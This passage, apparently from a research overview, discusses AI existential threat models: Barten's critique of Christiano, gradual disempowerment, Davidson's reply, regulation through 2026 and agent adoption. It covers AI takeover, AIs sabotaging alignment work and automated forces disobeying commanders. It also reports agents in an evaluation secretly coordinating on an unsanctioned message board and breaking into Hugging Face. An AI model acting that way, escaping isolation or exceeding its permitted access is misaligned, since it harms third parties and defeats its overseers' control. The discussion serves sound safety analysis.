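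Barten could have replied better by asking what would keep such a society in place. One reader of Christiano's work argued that dependence on AI wouldn't keep it in place as long as people could still find and fix the AI's faults. Banning social media would be hard, for example, but YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm, which originally maximised clicks, so that it also learned from human feedback. The reader concluded that Part I becomes an existential threat only if the AIs seek power. Christiano agreed about the catastrophic versions, and his remark about lock-in comes from that reply. This argument makes a permanent dystopia caused only by bad proxies look less likely, but it also brings Part I closer to the takeover scenarios that Barten considers more dangerous.

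### Barten's update

After reading the comments, Barten wrote that Christiano's threat model, or at least most readers' interpretation of it, involved more powerful AIs than he had thought. These AIs would already be superhuman but for some reason would not yet have taken over, and many would hold positions such as chief executive or head of state. He agreed that in such a world all the AIs working together could cause human extinction, deliberately or as a side effect.

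He still considered this unlikely because he thought the AIs would keep each other in check and people would have chances to intervene as companies trained, tested, sold and adjusted the systems. He also expected almost all of the public to know of AI as an existential risk before Christiano's stories could happen. According to his organisation's research, about 19% already did. He still favoured rules at the point of application and didn't think the work was very urgent, but he was now less confident about giving any upper bound on the risk.

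The original bound of 0.1% probably depended a lot on how Barten classified the outcomes. People who agree completely about what is likely to happen could still give different figures for the risk in Christiano's stories. Suppose, for illustration, that a world full of AIs has a 5% chance of ending in an existential event, made up of 3 percentage points from coordinated takeovers, 1.95 from AIs that separately seize resources or power, and 0.05 from malfunctions. Someone who thinks the stories are only about malfunctions would put their risk at 0.05%, which is within Barten's bound. Someone who also includes the separate seizures would say 2%, and someone who includes everything would say 5%.

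Barten never divided his estimate in this way, so nobody can say exactly how much of it came from classification. But his first two premises excluded AIs that could individually take over or that ran large parts of the world, and he counted deliberate takeover by a group separately. Most of the deaths his critics had in mind came from these kinds of AIs. Once he accepted that the stories might include them, he still called the risk small but became less willing to put a limit on it. Barten has since worked with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute on a project to bring researchers closer to agreement on existential threat models.

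The classification also affects his remedy. His case for regulating models only after training assumed they were too weak to take over. If they are already superhuman, some may be able to take over, and by his reasoning those would first require a pause or successful alignment.

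## The same dispute in the gradual disempowerment debate

A year after Barten's post, in January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues released *Position*, a paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. It describes a threat model they call gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence over all three. The model involves neither malfunctioning machines nor a coordinated seizure of power.

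### Institutions that no longer need people

People influence large institutions partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they depend on people to run. Even a government that doesn't care about its citizens needs them to pay taxes and staff its offices, and it can't easily carry out an order that its soldiers refuse to follow. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the government loses a practical reason to look after people, and their votes may not be enough to make up for that loss.

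David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property made those states grow. Once machines do the work and the fighting, he says, an unemployed citizen with time to protest is mostly a burden to the state.

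Culture changes in a similar way. In the past, a group whose customs harmed its members tended to lose out to other groups. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect which he says believed in no violence and no sex. If a society no longer needs its members' work, it can adopt beliefs that are bad for them and still grow richer. Machines will also produce more of the culture and increasingly pass it on to each other.

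*Position* (2026), a later paper on taxing AI use, compares this future with states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. The comparison is better evidence for a loss of political influence than for a loss of welfare. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed.

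The losses also reinforce each other. Voters could use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend money on lobbying and changing public opinion. If opinion shifts far enough, voters stop asking for protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible in this way, and that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

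*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human agency on a scale from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. A low value describes a society at one moment, but for the disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. AI could do nearly all the work without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as people could still change the arrangement.

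Barten and the paper agree that a dangerous outcome doesn't require AIs to conspire and that governance matters, but they disagree about whether the governing institutions will keep working. Barten expects journalists, courts and legislators to correct harmful uses of AI, but in the paper these are among the institutions that stop responding to people. Barten also argues that a permanent dystopia would need a lot of coordination, but in the paper's account, competition could keep a bad system in place when nobody wants it.

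Kulveit and colleagues call for both technical research and governance to address this gradual loss of influence. Barten's remedy for Christiano's stories relies almost entirely on governance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, whereas Barten's remedy would interrupt the process.

### Davidson's reply

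Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, wrote what he called a very rough critical response in August 2025. His view on timing resembles Barten's. He thinks people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has started, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. He considers work on AI takeover and AI-assisted coups more urgent, because it may be too late to respond by the time either becomes apparent.

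Davidson also asks who would lose power if AIs did what their owners wanted. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own capital, and AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would still decide which films and ideas sold well. Presidents and chief executives could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. Davidson accepts that most people might still end up with very little power, but he doubts that everyone would.

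He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved, but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation. Someone who accepted his ratio and put extreme concentration at 10% would put these scenarios at about 1%, which is still ten times the bound Barten gave for Christiano's stories.

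This makes alignment much more important than Barten allows. Barten worried that better alignment would lead people to give AIs more powerful jobs. Davidson thinks that giving decisions to well-aligned AIs could be very good, and might even increase people's effective control. He is more concerned about AIs that don't seek power but also don't fully serve their users, a case he compares to Part I of Christiano's post with somewhat better alignment. He argues that even this case might not last, because people could set millions of AIs, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, to work on fixing the remaining faults. But if the AIs sabotaged that work, the danger would again be takeover.

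Concentrated power doesn't fit neatly into Barten's list of threat models. His coordinated multipolar takeover involves a team led by AI, whereas Davidson has in mind people who own or command AIs. One reader of the gradual disempowerment paper argued that rule by such people wouldn't be existential, because some humans would still control the future. But a permanent tyranny could count as an unrecoverable dystopia under Ord's definition, and AIs that faithfully obeyed the tyrants would make it harder to end.

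### The authors' answers

Jan Kulveit replied that the dispute depends on what "alignment" means. If it means carrying out what humanity would want on ideal reflection, he agrees that solving alignment would remove the problem. But if it means that an AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks people could still be disempowered. He expects a government's AIs to serve the government as an institution rather than the person in charge. Similarly, the British tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it.

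Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see gradual disempowerment coming and change the AIs' goals. Another reader pointed out that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each tried to go against Parliament. That history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss of power. Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy fits gradual disempowerment better. Although aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, they mostly missed out on the new wealth. But other humans gained that wealth, so the example supports Davidson's prediction of a shift in power at least as well as it supports total disempowerment.

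The argument about investment has the same problem. Duvenaud said in 2025 that ordinary people could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI, although bigger investors could. A commenter replied that such restrictions would apply at least as strongly to AIs. The restrictions would therefore leave more power with wealthy investors, rather than with machines.

A third author suggested that leaders might see the loss coming and accept it. A leader could take a deal that offered wealth and power for a hundred years, after which an AI would take over without constraints. Others would feel pressure to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson thought this story involved misalignment, because an aligned AI would keep representing the leader's interests. The third author disagreed and said the problem was that people sacrifice the long term for the short term.

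The same author argued that consulting people would become too slow. If AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to decide will lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for Barten's rules on powerful positions, because requiring human approval would put a company at a disadvantage unless its competitors had to follow the same rule. But it doesn't show that such rules are impossible, since governments already make whole industries follow costly safety rules.

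Duvenaud accepts that aligned AI advisers are the best reason for hope, but he doubts that good advice will be enough. People could see the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it. He also notes that the founders of several AI companies were convinced that AI was an existential risk and responded by joining the race. A disaster might not unite people either. After COVID-19, people disagreed over whether public health authorities had done too little or far too much. In comments summarised on the EA Forum, Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to protect human jobs but find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it.

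People might also have trouble noticing the problem. Some of Duvenaud's co-authors are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but the obvious measures are ambiguous. A fall in sexually transmitted disease could mean that public health had improved or that people had stopped meeting each other. The share of income going to humans seems clearer, but it would become ambiguous if people who had merged with machines demanded to count as human. Christiano's example of the police force raises the same difficulty, which weakens Barten's assumption that people will notice in time.

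Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. This estimate covers all causes, and he thinks the most likely path is partial gradual disempowerment followed by a faster takeover, so it can't be compared directly with Barten's 0.1% for Christiano's stories. He told 80,000 Hours that his estimate would be only 5% to 10% if he thought a future shaped by unrestrained competition was good in itself. At least 60 percentage points of his estimate therefore come from futures that someone with different values might welcome.

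### Regulation up to December 2026

Barten's argument depends on regulation arriving before the damage becomes permanent. So far, governments have regulated AI while still depending on human workers and taxpayers. Their record is evidence of how quickly they can act, but much weaker evidence of whether they would act once that dependence ended.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, Barten's model for regulating uses, in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025. Most duties for high-risk uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In November 2025 the Commission's *Digital Omnibus* proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Barten was right that governments would write such rules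 despite competitive pressure. But five years is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress, and the existence of a law doesn't show whether inspectors who relied on AI would still recognise failures.

Barten also mentioned talks about keeping AI out of nuclear weapon systems. In November 2024, nine months after his post, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can quickly agree on a narrow limit when neither wants to cross it. The statement included no way to check compliance, and it would not stop officials from relying more and more on AI for the warnings and advice behind their decision.

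Legal action has been faster after a visible failure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

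A lawsuit within four months is close to what Barten predicted. But the agents were taking part in a test, so rules about which jobs an AI may hold might not have prevented the attack. The case also began with a break-in that investigators could reconstruct, whereas in Part I harm can build up without any single event that would give a court a reason to step in.

Congress has been slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the most capable models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, which goes beyond rules on uses and towards the limits that Barten reserves for the threat of takeover. If Congress passed one of them, the SAFE AI Act, in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in mid-2028. Legislatures sometimes move much faster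 after a disaster, so this delay is only weak evidence about what Congress would do in an emergency.

International rules on autonomous weapons have taken longer still. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing them (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. This is a bad sign for avoiding the scenario in Part II, in which automated armed forces stop obeying their commanders. It may be a poor guide to civilian rules, though, because a country can regulate AI in its own police or hospitals without giving up an advantage in war.

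### How quickly people adopt AI

Barten expected AIs to enter powerful positions over decades, with years between deployments. Consumer agents have spread much faster than that. According to CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half. That is about one person in forty. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

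Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. The Muse figure doesn't refute them, because opening an account takes minutes and is weak evidence of how much people use the agent or what they trust it to do. A company that wants an AI to run a department has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If organisations remain slow to do this, Barten's regulators will have more time.

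The figure counts against a general assumption that new AI systems take years to reach large numbers of people, but it can't show whether governments and companies will delegate important decisions as readily as people delegate their shopping. A product used by millions can also expose them all to the same fault at once, which makes correlated failure easier to imagine. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Barten's wish for low-tech fallback systems fits that advice.

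### The 2026 review of threat models

Barten's project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute has begun with *Solving the Right Problem*, Existential Risk Observatory's systematic review of existential threat models. The team is looking for documents that develop threat models or propose ways to classify them, and has asked experts to suggest any it missed. The project's page lists candidate documents the team had not finished reviewing and reports no results.

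*Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* gives self-improvement leading to takeover, both of Christiano's stories, and gradual disempowerment as examples of existential threat models. After the review, the Observatory wants to ask how useful alignment would be against each one and how accurate it would need to be. Those questions bear on Barten's disagreement with Davidson. The list contains threats that different researchers consider existential, without probabilities, so it doesn't mean Barten has changed his own estimate.
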